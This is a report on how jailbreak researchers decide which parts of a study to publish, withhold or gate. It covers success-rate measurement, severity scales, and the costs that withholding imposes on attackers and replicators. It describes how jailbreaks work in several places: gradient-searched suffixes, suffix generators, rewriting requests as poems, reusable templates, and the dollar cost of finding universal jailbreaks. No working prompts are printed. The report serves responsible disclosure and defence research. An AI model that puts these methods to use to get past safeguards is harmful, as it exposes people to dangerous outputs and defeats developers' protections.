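# Partial release of jailbreak research: what to publish, what to withhold, and how results stay checkable

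## What a jailbreak study produces and what can be held back

A jailbreak is an input to a language model, or a method of producing such inputs, that makes the model give output its safeguards should block. Typically the model refuses a harmful request when it is made plainly but answers when it is put in another form. Academics, companies and hobbyists look for jailbreaks, largely so that developers can fix them, and many publish what they find. However, the evidence that would convince a sceptical reader that an attack works would often also let that reader carry it out. Researchers usually compromise through partial release, publishing some of what a study produced and withholding, restricting or delaying the rest.

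### What a jailbreak gets past

Developers defend a model in layers. One layer is safety training, which changes the model itself so that it tends to decline requests such as those for help with malware. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, that jailbreaks exploit the tension between wanting a model to do as users ask and wanting it to refuse sometimes. Training also cannot cover every way of phrasing a request.

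Safeguard classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous uses. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had set the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 with a wide margin, so that they block some harmless requests but let fewer harmful ones get through. Access controls and later monitoring of use add further protection.

The layers help. Kumari cites Anthropic's own figures, in which one set of classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. But a jailbreak can still work on a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests, as Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found when they re-tested known attacks on newer models. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.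 Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

### How researchers score an attack

The main result in most jailbreak papers is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. To measure it, researchers apply the attack to each request in a list of harmful requests, often 50 or 100 of them, and send the result to the model under test. A judge then marks each answer a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with written scoring instructions.

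Suppose a team tries attack A once on each of 50 requests and gets harmful answers to 20, a success rate of 40%. Another team's attack B works on any single try 10% of the time, but that team allows ten tries per request and counts the request as a success if any try works. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per try. For B, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. B's published success rate is therefore higher than A's, even though A is four times as likely to work on any given try.

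Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the same pair of figures to argue that such a gap does not by itself show which attack is better. The comparison is valid only if both rates measure the same quantity well. The formula comes from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, who caution that real requests differ in difficulty and that many attacks adapt from one try to the next.

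The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues ran a group of translation-based attacks on 50 requests against each of three models, 150 cases in all. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

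In *JailbreakBench*, a shared test suite for jailbreaks, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six automatic judges of jailbreak success with the majority vote of three experts. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language-model judge agreed 90.7% of the time. A published success rate therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the judge, the number of tries and the model's settings, none of which is dangerous to publish.

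### From the bare finding to the harmful answer

An artifact here is anything a study produces that others could use. The list below runs roughly from the least to the most directly usable.

1. The bare finding is the statement that some technique gets past a named model's safeguards. Users of the model and policymakers need it to know how far to trust the safeguards. An attacker learns only that a search would pay off.
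2. Aggregate results are success rates broken down by model, type of request and judge. Buyers comparing models need them, and so do peer reviewers and anyone who has to decide which weakness to fix first. They also tell an attacker which model is softest.
3. A conceptual description explains in a paragraph or two what weakness the attack exploits. Other developers need it to work out whether their own models share the flaw, and researchers need it to tell a new attack from an old one under a new name.
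4. The full algorithm sets out every step precisely enough for a competent programmer to rebuild the attack. Designers of defences need this much, since a fair test of a defence uses attacks tailored to it. So do replicators, the honest researchers who try to confirm a published result.
5. Code is the algorithm in runnable form, with its configuration files. It saves replicators weeks of work and removes doubt about details the text left out, and people who compare many attacks side by side can hardly do without it. Attackers save the same weeks.
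6. A template is the reusable part of a jailbreak prompt, into which a user can insert any request (the inserted request is the payload). Developers need templates to build filters and to check that a fix holds. Using one takes no understanding of why it works.
7. A working prompt is a finished input that succeeds as it stands. Replicators need working prompts to repeat the exact experiment, and developers can train models to resist them.
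8. Harmful outputs are the answers the model gave. Anyone who doubts the judge needs them, because two judges can only be compared fairly on the same saved answers. To a criminal, a correct and detailed answer is what the whole attack was for, and reading it requires no model at all.

The order is rough. Code that searches for new prompts automatically may remain useful longer than any prompt it has found, since a developer can block a known prompt on a model it hosts. Chao and colleagues tested a popular template from a public website, which succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so popular. Vicuna is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, so its developer cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

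The content of an output also matters. Many "harmful" answers in test suites repeat what a search engine would find, and some, like the 31 translations, contain nothing harmful.

Publication can also make an unchanged jailbreak more dangerous, and recent severity scales account for this. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks adds up four scores, including one for discoverability. A technique gets the maximum discoverability score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since proposed a similar scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), that scale gives its top score for ease of discovery to a technique that anyone can look up.

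Both scales are early versions and cover only cyberattacks. On both, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however public it is. The case for withholding anything about such a jailbreak is weak.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Some researchers complain that withheld prompts make a result irreproducible, and others reply that the method section contains everything needed. They are often talking about different things, and the standard vocabulary doesn't help much. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible if an independent group obtains it with the original researchers' artifacts, and replicable if the group obtains it with artifacts it developed entirely on its own. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*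 records, so older papers may mean the opposite. Describing what the checker does is safer than relying on either word.

A checker can rerun the same files, which requires the code or the working prompts, the list of requests, the judge, and a model that still behaves as it did. Chao and colleagues attribute the many jailbreak results that nobody can rerun to withheld prompts, closed code, and commercial models that change behind their interfaces. Full release would solve the first two problems. Even on a model that never changes, one failed rerun proves little if the model picks its words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their language-model judge counted as harmful.

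Reimplementing the attack from the text is a harder test and in some ways a better one. In the first version of its badging page, ACM called repetition with the original researchers' own files "a weak form of reproducibility". Rerunning the same code also reproduces any bugs in it. A reimplementation needs the full algorithm but not the original prompts. It can confirm that the method works, though the exact percentage will rarely match. Even when Chao and colleagues ran one well-known attack from its standard public code, they got lower success rates than earlier reports, which they attributed mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

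The remaining possibility is that a trusted third party confirms the claim and everyone else relies on its word. Some computer systems conferences already do something close to this. Under the rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a review committee uses the researchers' files to try to reproduce the paper's main results, and awards a badge if what it gets is consistent with the paper's claims. This check would work just as well if only the committee saw the files, which is why it appeals to people with dangerous material. But readers have to trust the committee, and they can't build on files they don't have.

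If a study publishes its algorithm but withholds its prompts, readers can't rerun the original tests, but they can reimplement the method. A third party can still confirm the results of a study that withholds both, provided someone suitable agrees to do the work.

### Five ways to release part of a study

Researchers have five main ways of holding something back.

- Withholding the working prompts means publishing how the attack works, often with code, while keeping back the finished inputs that succeeded.
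- Redacting the method means leaving out or blurring steps of the description itself, so that a reader learns what kind of attack it is but cannot rebuild it from the paper.
- Sharing on request, or gated access, means giving code, prompts or outputs only to people who apply and whom the researchers approve.
- Demonstrating only on retired or patched models means showing the attack where it can no longer do much harm, on a hosted model that its developer has withdrawn or has already fixed.
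- Delaying publication, usually as part of coordinated disclosure, means telling the affected developers first and publishing after an agreed or announced period.

In practice, researchers combine these approaches. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), which introduced a tool that generates jailbreak templates automatically, notified the developers of the large closed models it had tested before going public, and offered the templates only to people with verified educational email addresses. *PAPILLON* (2024) promises public code and scripts but limits prompts and harmful outputs to verified researchers who ask. *ADVERSA* (2026) names the general kinds of framing that worked and shares the exact prompts only with researchers who request them. It gave the developers no advance notice, on the ground that the weakness was already well known.

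The reluctance to publish is about as old as the research. Chao and colleagues, whose own test suite keeps an open repository of jailbreak prompts, trace it to two 2023 studies, one by Wei and co-authors and one by Zou and co-authors. Practice in a neighbouring field suggests that no settled norm has followed. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that, of 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, 27 had released source code or prompts and 27 had withheld them.

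The split comes from a disagreement about who gains from openness. Chao and colleagues argue that attackers have little left to learn, since the code for most attacks is public and most of the information needed to answer the test requests can be found with a search engine, while defenders can train models on published prompts. The release statement in *ADVERSA* is based on the opposite judgment, that exact templates would help malicious users more than they would help research. Each restriction has to be judged separately on whether it hinders attackers more than it hinders replicators.

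Attackers and replicators need different things from a jailbreak study. An attacker needs one prompt that currently works on one model for one purpose, and if no such prompt is published, an older one or a few hours of trial and error may be enough. To confirm a 65% success rate, a replicator needs the failures as well as the successes, along with the request list, the judge's instructions and the number of tries. Researchers who withhold a whole archive because it contains some working prompts also withhold this material, most of which is no use to an attacker.

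## Estimating what each withheld part costs attackers and replicators

Researchers who decide what to release artifact by artifact need to estimate three things for each one: how much time or money withholding it would add for an attacker, how much it would add for a replicator, and whether something equally useful is already public. These estimates can't be exact, but rough ones are usually enough because the differences between artifacts are large.

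### Putting a price on an absence

An attacker who can't get an artifact can rebuild it from whatever the researchers did publish, or can use some other jailbreak that serves the same purpose. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper route. Withholding therefore costs the attacker

min(R, S) − U

where R is the cost of rebuilding the artifact, S is the cost of finding a substitute, and U is what it would have cost to use the artifact if it had been public. For a working prompt, U is almost zero.

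S doesn't apply to replicators, because a different jailbreak that works just as well is no evidence for or against the published claim. A replicator's cost is therefore R − U. R is also often higher for replicators than for attackers, because a replicator's version has to match the original, not just work.

Suppose a programmer could rebuild a template from the paper in eight hours, or find an equally effective public one in an hour. Withholding the template delays an attacker, who can use the public one, by one hour and a replicator, who needs the original, by eight. If the researchers also cut the algorithm from the paper, the attacker's delay is still one hour, but the replicator can no longer reimplement the attack.

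The estimate depends on which attacker the researchers have in mind. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), describes attackers by what they know about the model, how many queries they can send, which other AI models they can use, and how much time, computing power and money they have. R will differ greatly between a teenager with a web browser and a well-funded criminal group. It makes sense to estimate it for both, because a restriction that stops only the teenager may still be worth having if a teenager could do the harm in question.

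A team can estimate R by giving its draft paper to a colleague who has never seen the code, or to an AI coding agent, and timing the replication.

The table gives starting estimates, which each team would have to replace with figures for its own study.

| Withheld artifact | Cost to an attacker | Cost to a replicator | Where to look for a public equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | Small: the attacker has to guess which models are worth trying | Total: there is no claim to check | Earlier papers on the same model |
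| Aggregate results | Small: no ranking of soft targets | No figure to compare a new result with | Public leaderboards |
| Conceptual description | Large if the idea is new, close to nothing if it is an old idea renamed | No way to tell which weakness to test | Surveys of known attacks |
| Full algorithm | Rediscovering the steps, or switching to another attack | Reimplementation becomes impossible | Papers on closely related attacks |
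| Code | Minutes to weeks of rebuilding | The same work, plus doubt about whether the rebuild is faithful | Open libraries of attacks |
| Template | Writing a new one from the description | No test of the original wording | Prompt collections and forums |
| Working prompt | Small if the developer has blocked it, possibly large if not | No exact rerun | Prompt collections and forums |
| Harmful outputs | Depends on whether the content is available elsewhere | No rescoring with another judge | Search engines and textbooks |

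### What is already public

Many jailbreak prompts are already public. Hong and colleagues released JailbreakDB, a collection that anyone can download. It contains 445,752 distinct jailbreak entries from 14 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts for comparison. Each entry pairs a user's message with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and has labels for its source and tactic. A paper that printed 20 more jailbreak prompts would increase the number of jailbreak entries by less than 0.005%.

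That percentage isn't a good argument for printing them. An entry is labeled a jailbreak because somebody collected it as one, and it may not work on any model in service today. The popular template that failed on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Chao and colleagues' tests would still count as an entry. Researchers can instead check whether a public prompt does the same job as the withheld one by running the nearest public prompts through their own test, on the same model and for the same kinds of request. If one of them does about as well, S is close to zero and withholding achieves little.

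FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Gleave co-founded, has published dollar figures for S for some models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, built tools to combine them, and ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations against each of four leading models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and put the cost there above $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine.

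Withholding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would thus have cost an attacker something like $58, and withholding one for Fable 5 could have cost more than $14,000. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would pay more, so these prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. They suggest that the case for withholding is strongest for models with the strongest safeguards. An attacker can also move to a weaker model, and then the relevant S is the lowest price of jailbreaking any model that can do the job.

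### What AI agents rebuilt from published papers

R has probably fallen sharply for code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn published jailbreak papers into working programs. One agent wrote a detailed plan from the paper, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line and sent back corrections. Where the original researchers had released usable code, the agents could consult it. Fang and colleagues then tested each rebuilt attack on the same model and request list as the original researchers, using the same judge where possible.

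The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, ranging from 3 to 96 minutes. In a sample of 12 attacks, each took about 3.9 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies meter use. Most of these were cached repeats, so the bill is small even for an amateur.

Over all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. The average difference is so small partly because overshoots cancel shortfalls. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and single attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. The procedure was also lopsided, since attacks got another round of repairs if they fell more than 10 points short but not if they overshot.

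For eight of the 30 attacks, the agents had no usable code and worked from the paper alone. The average success rate of these eight, calculated from the published table, was 85.6% of requests, compared with the 90.0% that the original researchers had reported. Even the least successful worked on 75% of requests, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker.

A replicator would be less sure how to interpret the results. Four of the eight attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and the other four fell short by 6 to 12 points. Some of this is noise, since a test with 50 requests and a true rate of 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 5 points. Some of it may come from the judging, because the original researchers used human judges for three of the eight attacks and Fang and colleagues used a language model instead.

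The 22 attacks with code came out about 2 points above their published rates on average. The code may not explain the difference, because these were different attacks from those without code, and some may have been easier to rebuild.

### How much the code added

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once from the text plus the official code, to separate the effect of the code from differences between attacks. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, while the original researchers had reported 77.0%. The agents' success rate from the text alone was therefore about 77% of their rate with the code (66.5 / 86.3).

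Results for individual attacks vary a lot around the average. The text-only column in the table below is calculated by taking each attack's rate with code in the main results and subtracting the gain that Fang and colleagues attribute to the code.

| Attack | Published rate | Text alone | Text plus code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 points |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 points |
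| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 points |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 points |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 points |

The five gains average 20.8 points, although the paper states 19.8. The difference seems to come mainly from the success rates with code, which average 87.1% rather than the stated 86.3%. This barely affects the main result, since the share of success that remains without code is about 76% using the recalculated averages and 77% using the paper's.

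Missing code seems to do little to hinder an attacker, who needs only something that works. All five attacks worked on at least half of the requests when the agents had only the text. An attacker who wants one particular answer might be unlucky, but can try again or try another attack. These results don't establish that missing code hurts a replicator more, even though a replicator needs to get the same figure.

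The evidence is weaker for replicators. When agents worked from the text alone, three of the five attacks came within 7 points of the published success rate. With the code, only two did, because the other three overshot by 9 to 20 points. The average absolute difference from the published rate fell only from 14.7 to 10.0 points with the code. In these results, the code raised the attacks' success rates more than it improved their agreement with the published ones.

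However, the agents read the official code but never ran it, and an honest replicator would normally run it. Fang and colleagues also picked some of the five because those had overshot the most, which exaggerates the mismatch.

A better argument for the inference is that replicators, unlike attackers, need code to interpret a failure. A replicator who rebuilt GTA from the text would get about 51% instead of the claimed 100%, and couldn't tell whether the claim was exaggerated or the rebuild had left something out. Even a faithful rebuild can miss the published figure. Fang and colleagues compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand, and one scored 13 out of 16 for faithfulness although its success rate was 13.5 points above the published figure. They couldn't have made that comparison without the original code.

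So the inference seems sound for simple attacks, where the paper's text contains nearly everything and the code added only about 5 points. For elaborate attacks, withholding the code greatly hinders both attackers and replicators. Fang and colleagues found that the code mostly supplied default settings and other small implementation choices, with no new ideas. A detailed list of settings might therefore close much of the gap for both.

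Several things limit how far these results carry.

- The with-and-without comparison covers five attacks, two of which are variants of a single method.
- "Text alone" means the full text. The agents copied templates word for word from the papers, so the results show what withholding code does and can't show what happens when researchers also withhold templates or redact the method.
- All 30 attacks work through a model's ordinary text interface. Attacks that need a model's internals, such as its parameters, may depend much more on code.
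- The agents ran on strong commercial models. When Fang and colleagues gave the planning job to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, though a simpler attack that the agents had rebuilt from its paper alone did not suffer.
- In the main comparison, 28 of the 30 attacks targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and success varied widely from one target model to another.

Newer models can be much harder to break. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures aren't comparable with the rates above because the attacks and requests were different. But a loose rebuild that works half the time on GPT-4o may not work at all on a well-defended model, where an attacker could need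 far more effort to make up for the missing details.

### How serious the jailbreak is

These estimates cover the resources needed to get a jailbreak but leave out what an attacker gains from having it. In mid-2026 developers began to propose common criteria for assessing that gain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the company restored a model it had suspended under US export controls, set out four.

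- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models. It is high if the jailbreak speeds up even experts.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A technique that works on the first try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
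- Discoverability is how easily somebody can obtain the technique in the first place.

In July Anthropic turned the criteria into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores capability gain first, and a jailbreak that scores zero there is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

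Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find Log4Shell then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero for capability gain.

Researchers can estimate what attackers gain from a jailbreak by giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic did this after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested, including at least eight older or smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to those models and the original report could repeat the check.

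The Frontier Model Forum's first framework, which Kumari reported in November 2026, uses nearly the same criteria under the names capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware, each criterion gets a score from zero to three. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The total determines a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how high or low that rating can be. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one without safeguards. A three for capability scope means the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

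### Which scores a publication choice can change

Publication affects discoverability most directly, but on Anthropic's scale a technique that is easy enough to find gets the full score even if nobody has published it. Withholding a technique that others would find in an afternoon therefore does little to reduce the score. The Forum's version depends even more on how hard the technique is to find, since a zero implies that finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure.

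Withholding parts of a paper also affects ease of weaponization, but only partly. Anthropic scores this factor assuming the attacker already knows the technique. If a paper explains its algorithm but omits the code and prompts, attackers can learn the technique from it, so the omissions can only add to the remaining work. For a simple attack, that work may take an AI agent half an hour. Redacting the method or delaying the paper affects discoverability instead.

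Capability gain and breadth depend mostly on the jailbreak and the model, and release decisions don't change them. They account for up to six of the twelve possible points in the Forum's framework. A jailbreak that scores three on both is serious no matter how carefully its discoverers guard it, which is a reason to report it to the developer quickly.

Harmful outputs are an exception. Suppose a jailbroken model finds an unknown software vulnerability and the researchers publish the details. The jailbreak's capability gain then falls, as it did for Log4Shell. This improves the score, but only because attackers no longer need the jailbreak to get the vulnerability. Researchers should therefore score capability gain as it stands before publication.

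Some scoring systems leave publication out altogether. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes the score that 0DIN uses in its bug bounty, a programme that accepts reports of jailbreaks:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, RT is the share of tested subjects on which it works, and FD is the average quality of the answers it obtains. A jailbreak gets the same score whether its discoverer reports it only to 0DIN or posts it on a public forum. That is reasonable for ranking incoming reports, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to publish.

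## Publishing the algorithm and withholding the working prompts

When researchers publish an attack's algorithm but withhold the working prompts, anyone who wants a prompt has to produce it, which takes some mix of computation, skill and luck. Withholding the prompts hinders an attacker only as much as these requirements do.

Withheld prompts are sometimes easy to recreate because the search for a prompt is quick, the code is already public, or the method is simple enough to describe in a sentence. At least one of these was true of every study below that withheld something, although withholding may still have been worthwhile for prompts against the best-defended models.

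### Computation, skill and luck

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known automatic search for suffixes, strings of characters that make a model comply when a user adds them to the end of a harmful request. Most of these suffixes are gibberish, so an attacker can't guess one and has to run the search.

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) timed the search on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Finding a separate suffix for each of 100 requests took 122 hours, or about 73 minutes per request. Finding one suffix to use on all of them took six hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 100 separate suffixes would cost about $244 and the single suffix $12.

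Rewording a request by hand can make up for a weak suffix. When some requests to GPT-3.5 still failed, Zou or a colleague reworded them, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. An attacker with a little skill could probably do the same.

The search makes random choices, so two runs with the same settings find different suffixes. Zou and colleagues ran the search twice against the same pair of open-weight models and reported the better of the two results for each commercial model. Someone who runs their code once may get worse results without having made a mistake.

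### What Zou and colleagues kept back

Zou and colleagues withheld very little, and their code was public from the start. In the paper, they print only fragments of the prompts, which they say is "to mitigate harm". But in their ethics statement, they argue for disclosing the research "in full", on the grounds that the techniques were simple, resembled earlier work, and would have occurred to any dedicated team.

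On the project website, Zou and colleagues warn that some of the exact strings they include will probably stop working. Willison (2023) reported on his blog on 27 July 2023 that he had tried one of their strings on ChatGPT and it worked as described. At least one working prompt was public, along with the means of making more, so leaving the others out of the paper can hardly have slowed anyone down.

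The real protection came from Zou and colleagues sharing their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. This gave the companies time to block the particular strings, but not all the others that could be generated, a supply the website describes as virtually unlimited.

### How the search became cheaper

An estimate of how long a search takes can go out of date quickly. Liao and Sun trained a small language model on suffixes that had worked to write new ones. It produced 200 suffixes for each of 100 requests in six minutes. For 99% of the requests, at least one of the 200 worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model. The original search, run separately on each request, took 122 hours and succeeded on 1%.

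That comparison favors the generator, which had 200 tries per request while the original search had one. Liao and Sun had also chosen 56 of the 100 requests because even an extended version of the search had failed on them. On 30 requests picked at random, the original search succeeded on 20%. The generator is still faster, though, and it came nine months after the original paper. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) then reported a generator that succeeded more often in fewer attempts, and *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* reported a faster search with nearly 100% success and released the code.

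A model that generates jailbreak suffixes is more useful to an attacker than any single suffix it produces, so Liao and Sun planned to keep their generator offline. They would publish the code for collecting suffixes, since the original search method was already public. Verified organisations could request the generator's suffixes, or possibly the generator itself.

It makes sense to withhold the generator as well as the suffixes. Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 requests to collect the generator's training data. At 73 minutes per request, an attacker would need about 540 GPU-hours to repeat that, or more than $1,000 at the assumed price, and would then have to train the model. If only the suffixes had been withheld, an attacker with the generator could have produced new ones in about four seconds per request.

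The generator became easier to get than the plan suggests. The same paper's introduction directs readers to the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The page offered the files to people who shared their contact information and agreed to use the model only for safety research. Yet according to a statement further down the page, only people and organisations with verified identities would receive it. Clicking to accept a condition is a much weaker barrier than an identity check, so researchers who announce a restriction should make sure the download page enforces it.

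### Rewriting requests as poems

Some attacks need no code. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent every poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. They got unsafe answers 62% of the time. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

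They then used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse. The requests got unsafe answers 8.08% of the time in plain prose and 43.07% of the time in verse.

Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems they used as jailbreak prompts. They instead printed a harmless example in the same form, a poem about a baker written to get instructions for making a cake. They also published each withheld poem's success rate, which ranged from 24% to 84%, and the type of harmful content it was written to elicit.

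None of this could hide the method, which is clear from the paper's title. An attacker doesn't need to write verse, since DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a poem in a single pass. Bisconti said in a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, that rewriting requests in nearly any other style also gets them past the guardrails.

The hand-written poems may still have been worth withholding because they worked more often than the automatic conversions against the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the poems but only 5.45% of the conversions. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 45% and 9.69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and 66.73% of the conversions. The two sets contain different requests, which could explain part of the gap. If most of it comes from the quality of the writing, withholding the poems reduced an attacker's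 success rate by about four fifths on these two Claude models but only a third on Gemini.

A replicator can write 20 new poems and compare their average rate with the original 62%. The published rates for individual poems have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 3.8 points (17 / √20). If the new poems were as good as the originals and the models hadn't changed, the new average should usually be within 8 points of the old one.

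A much lower result would be hard to interpret, because the replicator might be a worse poet or the original poems might be unusually successful. The results table is headed "Top 20", which suggests that Bisconti and colleagues picked the poems from a larger set. If they did, newly written poems should do worse on average even if the effect is real.

The larger experiment is easier to repeat, though not exactly, because DeepSeek-R1 received five of the withheld poems as examples of style. A replicator would have to supply five others. The judging is repeatable in principle, since all three judges were open-weight models, but it has weaknesses that outsiders can't assess from the text:

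- Each judge was also one of the 25 models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse as well.
- The judges could count an answer as unsafe merely for engaging compliantly with a harmful request. The paper shows only the opening words of two unsafe answers, so readers can't tell how many would have helped a criminal.
- Human annotators labelled 600 outputs, about 1% of the roughly 60,000, although the introduction puts the share at 5%.

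Other researchers took up the idea without the original poems. A month later, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) extended it to Portuguese, citing a Guardian report that anyone able to write simple verses could use the technique. This shows how easily the idea spread, but it is weaker evidence for the published rates than rerunning the 1,200 conversions on the same models would be.

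According to the article in The Indian Express, the method had worked on 31 AI systems by 2026. That count comes from the original group, so it extends their result but doesn't independently confirm it. The article also quoted a line of verse from one such prompt, so researchers who withhold their prompts evidently need to tell journalists what not to print.

### Full code, with and without the prompts

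*PAPILLON* promises public code but reserves the prompts and harmful outputs for verified researchers. However, the program is designed to produce such prompts, and it does so quickly, succeeding on 80% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 27 queries per success. It did just as well when Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote the prompts instead of GPT-3.5. The paper's appendix also prints the instructions the program gives the model for writing the prompts.

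Without the finished prompts, an attacker who has the code therefore needs a few dozen queries per request. Withholding the code too might not have added much protection, because the AI agents in Fang and colleagues' experiments rebuilt published attacks in about half an hour. The restriction on harmful outputs is easier to defend, because the code alone doesn't give an attacker those outputs.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) published almost everything, including code, logs and working prompts, and printed their main template in full. They reported success on all 50 test requests for many models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

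Sceptics who doubt the claimed 100% success rate can read the saved answers in this release and score them again with another judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues themselves warn that the judge was wrong about around 20% of the successes on Claude 2.1, which would bring the true rate nearer to 80%. To check *PAPILLON*'s 80% on GPT-4, a reader has to apply for the prompts and outputs or run the whole attack again.

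Publishing the template helped attackers more than publishing the suffixes did. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template worked on every request without a suffix, so attackers only had to copy it from the paper. Each suffix was made for one request and one model. Someone with a different request would usually have to run a new search, although a few suffixes worked more widely or were useful starting points for the next search. A team with a similar attack could publish suffixes like these and withhold the template. Replicators could still inspect the search results, but they couldn't rerun the successful inputs.

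### What a rerun can confirm

Researchers who have the algorithm but not the working prompts can still measure the algorithm's average success rate. Several groups have done this for Zou and colleagues' search algorithm on Llama-2-7B-Chat and have reported very different results.

| Source of the figure | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Original experiment, 100 requests | 56% |
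| Earlier rerun cited by Andriushchenko and colleagues | 50 requests, GPT-4 as judge | 54% |
| Liao and Sun | 30 random requests, two automatic judges that both had to find harm | 20% |
| *PAPILLON* | Budget of 100 instead of the original 500, stricter judge | 2% |

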